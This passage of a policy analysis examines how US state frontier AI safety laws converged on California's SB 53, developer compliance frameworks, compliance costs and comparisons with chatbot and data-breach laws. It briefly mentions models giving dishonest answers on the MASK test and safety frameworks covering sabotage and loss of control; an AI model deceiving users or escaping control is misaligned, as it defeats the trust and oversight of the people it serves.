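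Safety groups welcomed the audit but did not think it went very far. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and judge when they were ready for release. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a practical choice given what legislators could get passed, but worried that such modest standards might become the long-term norm.

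### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 after opposing similar bills, according to Engine. Part of the reason may be that the bill would have let developers comply through European or federal arrangements, which OpenAI had asked California to allow in 2025.

By April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

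In May OpenAI dropped its support for the liability shield. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to senators. She said that the company had backed the bill because it contributed to harmonization, and that some people had taken its silence on liability for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's central bargain and a spokesperson had told Wired that OpenAI supported the bill's approach. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had meanwhile called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had seen that political opinion was shifting.

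OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the same month and later described the result as "reverse federalism". Lehane said in July that states pass laws that mirror one another until together they amount to a national standard, which Congress can build on. He named three essential elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He credited California, New York and Illinois with aligning on them, but only Illinois requires an audit, so the other two states' laws are incomplete by OpenAI's own definition. In an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI praised the audit as strengthening the emerging model.

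OpenAI's interest in uniformity stayed fairly constant, but the text it would accept as the uniform rule shifted toward the version that was prevailing. Its support also has limits. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and wanted highly technical reviews left to federal experts, in line with the company's objections to the Massachusetts Senate's bill.

### The 40 percent estimate

Supporters of SB 315 often argued that three large states could set a standard for the country. Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, though they have only about 20 percent of the US population. Dougherty reported the 40 percent estimate without giving a method or source. It isn't clear whether "market" means customers, sales or the location of AI companies, which would give very different numbers.

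The argument for a national standard doesn't depend on the 40 percent market share. Davis Wright Tremaine based its talk of a national standard on developers offering the same models in those states as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, also without relying on market share. If no major developer would leave California, adding New York and Illinois changes the rules developers must follow but has little effect on whether they comply. A 40 percent share would matter more if developers were seriously considering withdrawal.

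### Utah's HB 286

Utah came closer than any other Republican-led state to testing whether the idea could win support from both parties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, while KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* gives $3 million. Both could be right if, as in New York, the higher figure was for repeat violations.

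A committee approved the bill unanimously. Federal officials had already privately urged Fiefia to abandon it, PYMNTS reported. In February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah lawmakers that the bill was "unfixable" and incompatible with the administration's AI agenda. The session ended on March 6 without the bill becoming law.

The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to any state law on frontier models, even one that fitted well with the others. If it had mainly feared conflicting rules, it could have asked Fiefia to match California's text or delete whatever went beyond it, but it did neither. It also opposed the bill even though half of it dealt with child protection, and Trump's December order had named child safety as a subject to leave to the states.

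The order of events suggests that the White House letter was decisive, and both PYMNTS and KSL attribute HB 286's failure to federal opposition. But other AI bills also failed in Utah that session. A bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, and KSL reported no White House letter about it. HB 286 might have failed without federal opposition, though its unanimous committee vote makes this less likely.

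Fiefia said afterward that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer". He planned to work with industry on the bill before the next session, and told Bloomberg Government that the bill might come back stronger (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026).

### Other bills that stopped

Bloomberg Government found AI bills stalling in other Republican-led states at the same time. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted restrictions on AI systems' use of people's names and images, but House Speaker Danny Perez preferred to let federal regulators lead. Those weren't frontier bills, so they are evidence of the political climate more than of how the template fared. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that rank-and-file Republicans still wanted to regulate AI, but that federal pressure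 works on governors and speakers, who occupy a "choke point".

Tennessee doesn't fit that account so well. Its frontier bill failed, but the state enacted a law that, by Engine's description, makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Engine called this the most aggressive line any legislature had drawn. A state government that was simply afraid of Washington would be unlikely to pass such a law. Legislators there may have cared more about chatbots than about catastrophic risk.

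CSIS found that Michigan's HB 4668 still defines covered companies by computing costs, much as New York did in June 2025, and requires an outside audit. It also lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents, so it is stricter than California's law in some places and looser in others. CSIS judged that the bill was not close to approval and might lose its more demanding parts if it advanced.

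Massachusetts senators set aside their copy of California's text and chose a stricter one, which is now in conference. Copying an enacted law evidently doesn't guarantee passage, even in a Democratic state.

### What caused the similarity

Only CSIS, among these sources, offers a full causal account of the convergence, which it attributes to "coevolution". In its view, the same experts, companies and advocacy groups worked on all the frameworks in America and Europe between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code of practice. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California Report and the transparency part of the European code. CSIS adds that key state lawmakers coordinated with each other, and that some of the advocacy groups had the same funders.

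The overlap of people explains why the first New York bill and California's looked related before either was law. It doesn't explain why they later became almost identical, because the same network had produced a New York bill with a different casualty threshold, a different test for large developers and a ban on dangerous deployments. The overlap is also suggestive evidence at best, because it doesn't show that any particular clause in a statute came from an expert.

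Copying is the better explanation for the wording. New York's legislators replaced their own definitions with California's, including the choice of verbs, and Illinois's legislators took text from both states. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which bills elsewhere shifted quickly toward SB 53 once it became the benchmark.

Lobbying helps explain why legislators wanted to copy the template. Schweikert reported that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", which fits what Kudon and OpenAI said in public. The evidence in New York is less direct. Companies had asked Hochul for a veto, and she gave them a law close to one they already had to follow. Except for the loss of whistleblower protections, the amendments served both uniformity and lighter rules, so it is hard to say how much each motive mattered.

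In Illinois the two aims conflicted. Uniformity would have meant leaving out an audit requirement, and Kudon objected to the audit on that ground. The legislature added one anyway, with the largest developers' consent. California's law thus set the upper limit for most of New York's provisions but only the minimum for Illinois's. CSIS's observation that state bills shed their most controversial provisions over time fits New York well, but not Illinois, or the Massachusetts Senate a few weeks after CSIS's analysis ended.

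Federal pressure probably did less to make the texts alike. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after Trump's order, when she and the legislature must already have been well into their negotiations. Illinois lawmakers cited federal inaction as their reason for going ahead. Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that opponents of federal legislation had given states time to demand more, so audits were now "table stakes" for any deal in Congress. He may be overstating how much Congress will feel bound by one state's law, but Illinois did add a duty during the delay.

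Federal pressure may also have kept the laws alike by stopping a competing bill in Utah. If Utah had enacted it, other Republican-led states would now have a second design to copy, one that includes child protection. The officials who warned most loudly about a patchwork may therefore have helped prevent one, without asking any state to adopt California's text.

### Whether federal threats kept the number low

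Critics of state laws could fairly object that the count is low only because federal pressure deterred legislators. What happened in Utah supports that objection, but New York and Illinois both went ahead after Trump's order. The pressure seems to have worked mainly within Trump's own party.

The difference federal pressure could have made can be roughly estimated. If it alone stopped the frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, then without it there would be six full statutes instead of three, and they would follow two designs. That assumption favors the objection, given Tennessee's other AI law. Even if all eleven states with a frontier proposal had enacted a full law, thirty-nine states would still have none.

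This assumes that the threats stopped bills from passing but not from being filed. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. But MultiState says that only a handful of the thousands of AI bills each session concern frontier safety, and the order clearly didn't stop legislators from filing AI bills in 2026. Most legislators had other priorities, such as chatbots and health insurance. Without federal pressure, a few more states would probably have frontier laws, including at least one led by Republicans, but the total would still be far below fifty. The laws would probably also be somewhat less uniform.

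## What developers do to comply, and what it costs

California's text has spread to two other legislatures. Its rules may also have spread through company practice, since the leading developers seem to run one safety program for all their users. It is harder to tell how much of that program is due to California, because the developers were doing a lot of it before SB 53 took effect, and European rules contain similar provisions.

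### Which developers meet both thresholds

The revenue test is easy to apply to the big technology companies, whose revenue far exceeds $500 million. The computing test is harder because developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders rely on estimates like those of the research group Epoch AI. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts Epoch AI's estimates for models including GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 against California's threshold.

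Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It is almost certainly wrong, however, to say that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above today's training runs. If it were right, the law would cover hardly anyone. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that a few developers, fewer than ten, already appeared to have models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025, and the threshold is less than seven times that figure.

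The companies' own documents are better evidence that they have trained frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published a framework that they present as meeting California's law. A cautious company might publish one without having trained such a model, but it would risk penalties for no obvious benefit.

For the rest, one has to go by circumstantial evidence such as the record in Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, an Oxford study that collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The likely position in late 2026 is this:

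- Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are almost certainly large frontier developers.
- Google, Meta and Microsoft very probably are. All three have revised their frameworks since SB 53 took effect.
- Amazon and NVIDIA have the revenue, but the only frameworks that Zhu lists for them date from February 2025. They may consider those good enough, or they may not think they have trained a frontier model.
- Alibaba also has the revenue. It, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) closed its evidence in June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Whether any of the four has passed 10^26 operations is not publicly established.

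The last group, companies that had promised nothing, matters most for judging California's influence. If SB 53 were changing their behavior, they should be publishing new frameworks, and they aren't. But the law may not apply to them. California also still has choices to make about which companies to cover, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues.

### One program for California and Europe

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic named the plan its Frontier Compliance Framework and said it would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". At first the company described it as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, which are all close to the dangers in California's definition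 of catastrophic risk.

In March 2026 Anthropic added risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. California's definition doesn't include manipulation, but CSIS notes that the EU's rules do, so Anthropic probably added the tiers with Europe in mind.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's frontier AI framework for California and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, five months after California's SB 53 took effect and one day after the Illinois House passed SB 315. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the document to meet the basic requirements of "various frontier AI laws", but it listed only California's and Europe's. The document doesn't mention New York or Illinois.

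OpenAI merges the European and Californian requirements by following the wider rule on each point. It uses the European term "systemic risk" and defines it to include California's catastrophic risks, with California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It also covers manipulation because the European rules do. Its single report on each model also serves as California's transparency report. The risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed, with no exception for users in any American state.

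Some of the paperwork still differs by place. OpenAI promises to update a model's report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Its Irish subsidiary's board oversees European compliance, while a single US company is responsible for complying with California's law. This is roughly what one would expect from Bradford's conditions. OpenAI does its testing once because testing is hard to divide between markets, but it separates the duties that are easy to divide.

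New York and Illinois should require few changes to OpenAI's document. It already promises to send incident reports "within the required deadlines" without giving a number of days, so a 72-hour limit doesn't require new wording, though staff will have to work faster. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and Illinois will require it to hire an auditor from 2028.

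xAI began with California alone. In the version dated December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with the California law and cited the statute by section. It issued a replacement, which xAI (2026) dates to June 30. By then its language had become more European, and the passages that Zhu quotes are about "systemic risk" and how xAI decides whether it is acceptable.

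Nothing suggests that any developer has built a separate version of a model for California, although companies can restrict access by place or person. CSIS reported that a federal export-control directive blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. State frontier laws give companies much less reason to divide their customers, because publishing a report costs far less than giving up the California market.

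### Separating California's influence from Europe's

The EU's rules came before the state laws. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have had to follow it since August 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026. The EU's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so any company offering a model above California's threshold in Europe already had European duties. In August 2025, six weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, METR (2025) was offering developers a free safety framework template based mainly on the European code.

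California's clearest addition to the European requirements is that SB 53 makes developers publish their disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that developers make the comparable European disclosures to regulators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how open developers are, likewise found that the EU's act requires little public disclosure from the companies that build foundation models. OpenAI's document reflects this difference by serving as the full framework for California but only a summary for Europe.

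Meta offers the closest test of California's influence alone, because it did not sign the European code. In April 2026 it published what it called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of its framework, along with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark (Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026)). The timing is consistent with California's influence, but Meta still has to comply with the EU's act by some other route and had a powerful new model to release, either of which could also explain the publications.

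### What developers published before any law

All twelve developers in Zhu's study had published a framework before SB 53 passed. Anthropic was first, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the month leading companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA followed in February 2025. Meta explicitly tied its Frontier AI Framework to the Seoul commitments.

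These early frameworks already covered much of what SB 53 later required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eleven addressed the security of model weights. Companies were also publishing system cards, which can serve as the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed.

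ZwillGen, another law firm, expected more work. It warned that SB 53 might require "an overhaul" of existing policies, because developers would have to be more specific, gather everything into one framework and answer in court for misleading statements. Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses give this some support. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but each wrote a separate legal document instead of relabeling the existing one.

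Anthropic describes its compliance framework as the document that meets the law's requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 requires a company to follow its *frontier AI framework*, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable as part of that framework. Anthropic's statement that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments is therefore true only of commitments in the compliance framework. A general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

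### How the frameworks changed after SB 53 took effect

If California had raised standards, the frameworks should have become stricter in 2026. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and coded each material change. The table shows the main revision each of five developers made after January 1, 2026.

| Developer | Revised document | Commitments loosened, removed or moved elsewhere | Tightened | Added |
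|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In total, developers loosened, removed or moved 106 commitments, tightened 41 and added 112. Meta made half of the additions. The counts give trivial and important promises equal weight, and Anthropic's row covers its voluntary policy. Still, the totals don't look much like a general rise in strictness.

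In a small example of the opposite effect, Microsoft loosened a commitment to match the legal minimum. It used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. The new version promises one at least every twelve months, a change Microsoft's changelog says was made "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review.

xAI dropped a number. Its December framework required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK before release, a low bar but one that an outsider could check. In June xAI replaced this with a general description of how it judges risk. Vague promises are safer for a company when a state can penalize it for breaking them, though Zhu found no explanation from xAI for this change or any of the 43 others in that revision. SB 53 requires a published justification for a "material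 modification" but doesn't define the term, so whether xAI should have given one is for California's attorney general to decide.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that all but xAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to their danger limits. Competition probably explains the weaker pledges better than the law does, since some of the companies now make a pause conditional on what their rivals do.

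Zhu mainly wanted to know whether companies tell the public what they have changed. Under the strict measure, a change is silent unless the company's own account of the revision identifies the change and its direction. By that measure, 60 percent of the material changes were silent in three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67 percent in five since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that companies leave out a lot.

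More favorably for the law, all nine cases in Zhu's records where a company replaced a framework with different text under the same version name date from before January 2026. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta made one that narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

Enforcement has barely begun. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said it had only been clarifying ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's separate legal framework appeared three months later, but there is no proof that the accusation prompted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also published in February, said it was too early to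 assess how such laws would affect companies' handling of risk. That is still largely true, because companies have had to comply for less than a year and in only one state.

### What the cost estimates measure

Critics of state laws often cite compliance costs, but most of the figures in circulation are for other laws. The most striking comes from a January article in Fortune (2026) arguing that a regulatory patchwork is crushing start-ups. PerceptIn, a small company, spent more than $344,000 on compliance for each deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development, and then closed. It closed about two months before the article appeared, when no state frontier law was in force, and the article's examples of clashing rules concern hiring software. The figure reflects one company's experience and has no bearing on what SB 53 costs Google.

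Academic estimates of compliance costs tend to come from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues that companies will have to automate compliance, cites a 2021 study that put the cost of the EU AI Act at up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, and a 2024 study that put it as high as €400,000 for some types of system. The 2021 estimate predates the act's rules on general-purpose models, which the EU added after ChatGPT appeared, so it can't include the cost of anything like a frontier AI framework.

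Percentages like these also don't transfer well to frontier models. *Defending Compute Thresholds* used Epoch AI's estimates to put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at around $100 million. Even a €400,000 compliance bill would be less than half a percent of that. At 17 percent, compliance would cost $17 million or more per model, but nobody has offered a reason to think that writing and following a framework costs nearly that much.

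Other critics give no figure. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, for example, warned of "heavy compliance burdens" from SB 53. An estimate would require developers to disclose how many people work on compliance and how much of that work they would have done anyway.

### The extra cost of a second and third law

A developer's total cost has three parts. The first is the testing and writing it already did voluntarily. The second is whatever the first law adds, such as a legal review of every public statement about catastrophic risk. Only the third part, the cost of what New York and Illinois add to California's requirements, is evidence of a patchwork.

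Developers have no duties under the New York and Illinois laws until January 1, 2027, so the extra cost of having three state laws can only be estimated roughly. Compared with a single national rule modeled on California's, the three laws would add eight summaries of in-house risk a year and up to two ownership statements for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can be subject to the full requirements. If each of these ten filings took a lawyer twenty hours at $1,000 an hour, they would cost $200,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of revenue.

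Fees could easily cost developers more than the filings. Suppose New York and Illinois each spent $5 million a year on administering their laws, and six developers shared the bills equally. Each would pay about $1.7 million. Fees and filings together would then come to roughly 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company and a tiny fraction of that for Google. These amounts are assumptions, and a larger staff in either state would raise them. But on any plausible figures, the filings, which critics mostly talk about, would cost less than the fees.

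The calculation leaves out the cost of the Illinois audit. Nobody knows yet how much that will be, and it comes more from Illinois having a stricter rule than from developers having a third rule to follow. The calculation also leaves out incident reports, which would be cheap to copy to a few more offices, and lawsuits, which could be expensive.

Developers' compliance so far suggests that covering another jurisdiction takes fairly little extra work when the rules are alike. OpenAI covered California and the EU in one document of about twenty pages, even though European law differs from California's far more than New York's does. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal legislation, treats California and New York as already requiring the same frameworks and system cards.

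A developer can combine rules only while they remain compatible. The low estimate depends on state officials accepting the same summaries and framework, and none has yet had the chance to accept or reject them.

### Start-ups that build on frontier models

Engine argues that the shared template "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else", because start-ups build products on the models it covers.

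Start-ups generally fall below the laws' thresholds, so the direct duties rarely apply to them. Training a frontier model cost about $100 million at early-2025 prices, which few start-ups could have paid. Most small companies can't afford heavy fine-tuning either. *Defending Compute Thresholds* estimated that fine-tuning a model of this size with more than 15 percent of the computing power used to train it would cost over $15 million.

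The thresholds don't address Engine's point about indirect costs, though, because a developer could pass its compliance costs on to its customers. Under the assumptions above, passing on all of the extra multi-state cost would raise a developer's prices by about 0.4 percent. A start-up that spends $100,000 a year on access to the developer's model would pay less than $400 more. Developers with higher revenue would need much smaller increases, and competition might stop them from raising prices at all.

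Delay would hurt start-ups more than higher prices would. If a developer held back a model for a month to finish its paperwork, a start-up that needed the model would lose a month too. The three laws require a report when a developer releases a model, but they impose no waiting period. Companies were already publishing system cards at release. Engine gives no example of a start-up that lost access, waited longer or paid more because of a frontier law. Its case is stronger for rules that apply directly to start-ups, such as those on chatbots.

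The thresholds could protect small companies less as computing gets cheaper, because a small company might then be able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations. It would owe the lighter duties in all three states, which should be manageable for a company that can pay for such a run.

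## Comparison with other state technology laws

Other state technology laws help show whether three closely matched frontier AI statutes in fourteen months are typical or unusual. Recent laws on chatbots and hiring software support the warning of a patchwork more than the frontier laws do. Data breach notice and consumer privacy laws are older, and show how state laws can develop over a decade or more.

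### Companion chatbots

Chatbot laws have spread faster than frontier laws. New York and California each enacted one in 2025. By June 2026, eleven states had laws that Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, called "broadly similar". MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the number as twelve but names the same eleven states. Both parties have backed such laws. Brennen counted eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control that enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026.

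Specialists disagree about whether state chatbot laws form a patchwork. In March, Gluck and Fryc (2026) wrote in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* that a patchwork was emerging because bills defined "chatbot" so differently. In June, MultiState thought states might be approaching a consensus.

The table compares four of the laws. The California column relies on Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The other columns follow the texts that legislators passed: Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* (2026).

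| Provision | California | Oregon | Washington | Georgia | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Able to sustain a relationship and meet social needs | Designed to simulate a relationship through three listed behaviors | Able to sustain a relationship | Nearly the same as Oregon | Nested, if a company applies the widest definition |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a user could be misled | If a user could be misled | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then every three hours | Nested |
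| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, with a prompt to take a break | Same as California | Every hour | Every hour | Nested in timing, additive in content |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are minors | Also users it has reason to believe are minors | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Users it should have known are minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Nested |
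| Self-harm protocol | Detection and referral to crisis services | Also further intervention if the user persists | Also covers eating disorders | Also covers eating disorders, with escalation | Nested |
| Age checks | None | None | None | Before sexually explicit features | Nested |
| Reports on crisis referrals | Yearly to the state, from July 2027 | Published yearly | Published yearly | Published yearly | Additive |
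| Who can sue | Users | Users | Users and the attorney general | Attorney general | Additive |

None of these laws requires anything that another forbids. A company could satisfy all four states' rules on reminders by showing every user a notice at the start and every hour afterward, along with a prompt to take a break. Gluck expects Washington's hourly rule to push some companies toward hourly notices for everyone. Georgia has the same hourly rule for minors, although MultiState lists it among the states that require reminders every three hours.

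Nested rules can still burden companies when customers notice them. An adult in Ohio might well be annoyed by an hourly reminder that exists because of a rule for children in Washington. A company could instead vary the reminders by state and age, but it would then have to maintain several versions and work out which users are children. Frontier developers that meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline don't have this problem, because their users never see the reports.

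The definitions differ more. California and Washington define companion chatbots by what they are able to do. Oregon and Georgia cover a chatbot only if it is designed to simulate a relationship in all three of these ways: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users but never asks such questions could therefore count as a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon. The three frontier statutes avoid this problem because they use the same numerical thresholds.

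Vague wording can burden companies even when states agree on it. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) that companies could not be sure whether Georgia's definition covered them. But Oregon's definition has much the same wording, so this objection is more about unclear wording than about differences between states.

Penalties can also accumulate. In Oregon, a user who suffers a loss or injury can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act doesn't define a violation, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns that each lapse could count separately. California's chatbot law already allowed private suits, although Engine describes Oregon's as the first to do so. Washington's law makes violations an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so a court can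 triple a user's actual damages. Contrary to Gluck's overview, Washington's law sets no fixed sum per violation.

Georgia's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, counting each day and each affected user separately. A company that knowingly omitted the required notices for a thousand users over ten days could face a $100 million penalty, far more than the $1 million California can seek for a violation of its frontier law.

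Tennessee is not in the table because it never made training an AI system a crime. Engine reported a felony for training AI to provide emotional support, but that provision and a right to sue for $150,000 were only in the introduced version of SB 1493. According to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), both chambers passed amendments on April 23 that replaced the text with a requirement for a study. TACIR, the state commission that must carry out the study, confirms in its *Research Plan* (2026) that the bill "would have made it a felony" to train AI for emotional support.

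The only chatbot rule Tennessee's legislators passed in that session bars companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. It also lets people sue, according to LexBlog (2026). Tennessee is therefore poor evidence that Republican legislators were ready to defy the federal government on AI, and the failure of its frontier bill looks less surprising.

If Tennessee's proposed felony had become law, it would have tested the idea that nested rules are mostly harmless. A developer could have complied with every state's law by training no companion model at all. But because developers train a model once for the whole country, Tennessee would in effect have imposed a nationwide ban on a product that Oregon and Washington allow with safeguards.

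The first states to act have since changed their rules. In September 2026, California added a duty to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). In October, New York banned a dozen features for minors. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies there must also offer several ways to check age and must delete the age data afterward. States that copied the 2025 laws now match versions that California and New York have since expanded.

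### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado shows that other states may not copy the first state's law, and that the law can fail even in the state that passed it. In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the country's first broad law on algorithmic discrimination. The act covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required developers and businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses using them also had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact.

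The law never took effect in that form. Legislators held a special session in August 2025 and moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a work group of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, technology companies and investors. On March 17, 2026, the work group unanimously proposed replacing the law, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a history of Colorado's AI bills. The work group's draft dropped most of the duties to manage risk in advance. Instead, a business would tell people when it was using software in a decision about them and explain an unfavorable result within 30 days. People could then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

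Opponents had meanwhile challenged the 2024 law in federal court. The Justice Department joined them, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the law and replaced it with one based on notice and disclosure. Engine reports that the new law takes effect in January 2027 and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

Bills modeled on the original law did badly elsewhere:

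- Connecticut legislators failed to pass a comprehensive bill in two sessions, then enacted the narrower SB 5.
- Virginia's governor vetoed a high-risk AI bill in 2025. The next year the state settled for a study of independent verification.
- New York's Senate passed a Colorado-style bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026.

Brennen called the result a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the retreat as part of a wider move from broad AI laws to targeted ones.

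Neither forecast fits Colorado's law well, since it did not become a national standard and the states did not each write a rival version. The patchwork warning holds up better for the narrower rules that replaced the law. For example, Colorado, Alabama and Washington all worked on limits to health insurers' use of AI in 2026, and Engine complains that such rules vary by both state and industry. A company selling software to hospitals, employers and insurers has to follow all of them.

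Frontier law has two advantages over Colorado's original law. California's law mostly required what the leading developers already did, while Colorado's required many ordinary businesses to adopt new practices. California's law has also been in force since January 2026, so companies have already paid to set up their compliance programs and have less to gain from repeal. Opponents of Colorado's law were still trying to avoid that expense.

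### Data breach notification

Breach notification laws require an organization to tell people when someone has gained unauthorized access to their personal data. California passed the first in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. No other state followed until 2005.

In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, revealed that criminals had obtained data on about 145,000 people. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Officials in other states objected, and the company extended the notices nationwide. Many legislatures then passed their own breach notification laws. By 2010, 46 states had one. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass theirs, in March 2018, fifteen and a half years after California passed the first.

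The warning about fifty state laws was therefore realistic for breach notification. Congress has considered general breach notification bills many times without enacting one. The state laws still differ on what counts as personal data, whether a company must notify people when harm is unlikely, and how quickly it has to act. Florida allows 30 days and Texas 60, while other states require notice without unreasonable delay. A company that meets the strictest deadline also meets the others, but each attorney general it must notify adds another filing.

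State data breach laws even partly conflict. California requires the letter to a victim to describe what happened, while Massachusetts forbids letters to its residents from describing the nature of the breach. No single letter can satisfy both states, so companies send different ones depending on where people live. This adds little work because each letter is already addressed to a particular person. A similar conflict over frontier AI frameworks would be much worse, because a published framework is the same document for everyone.

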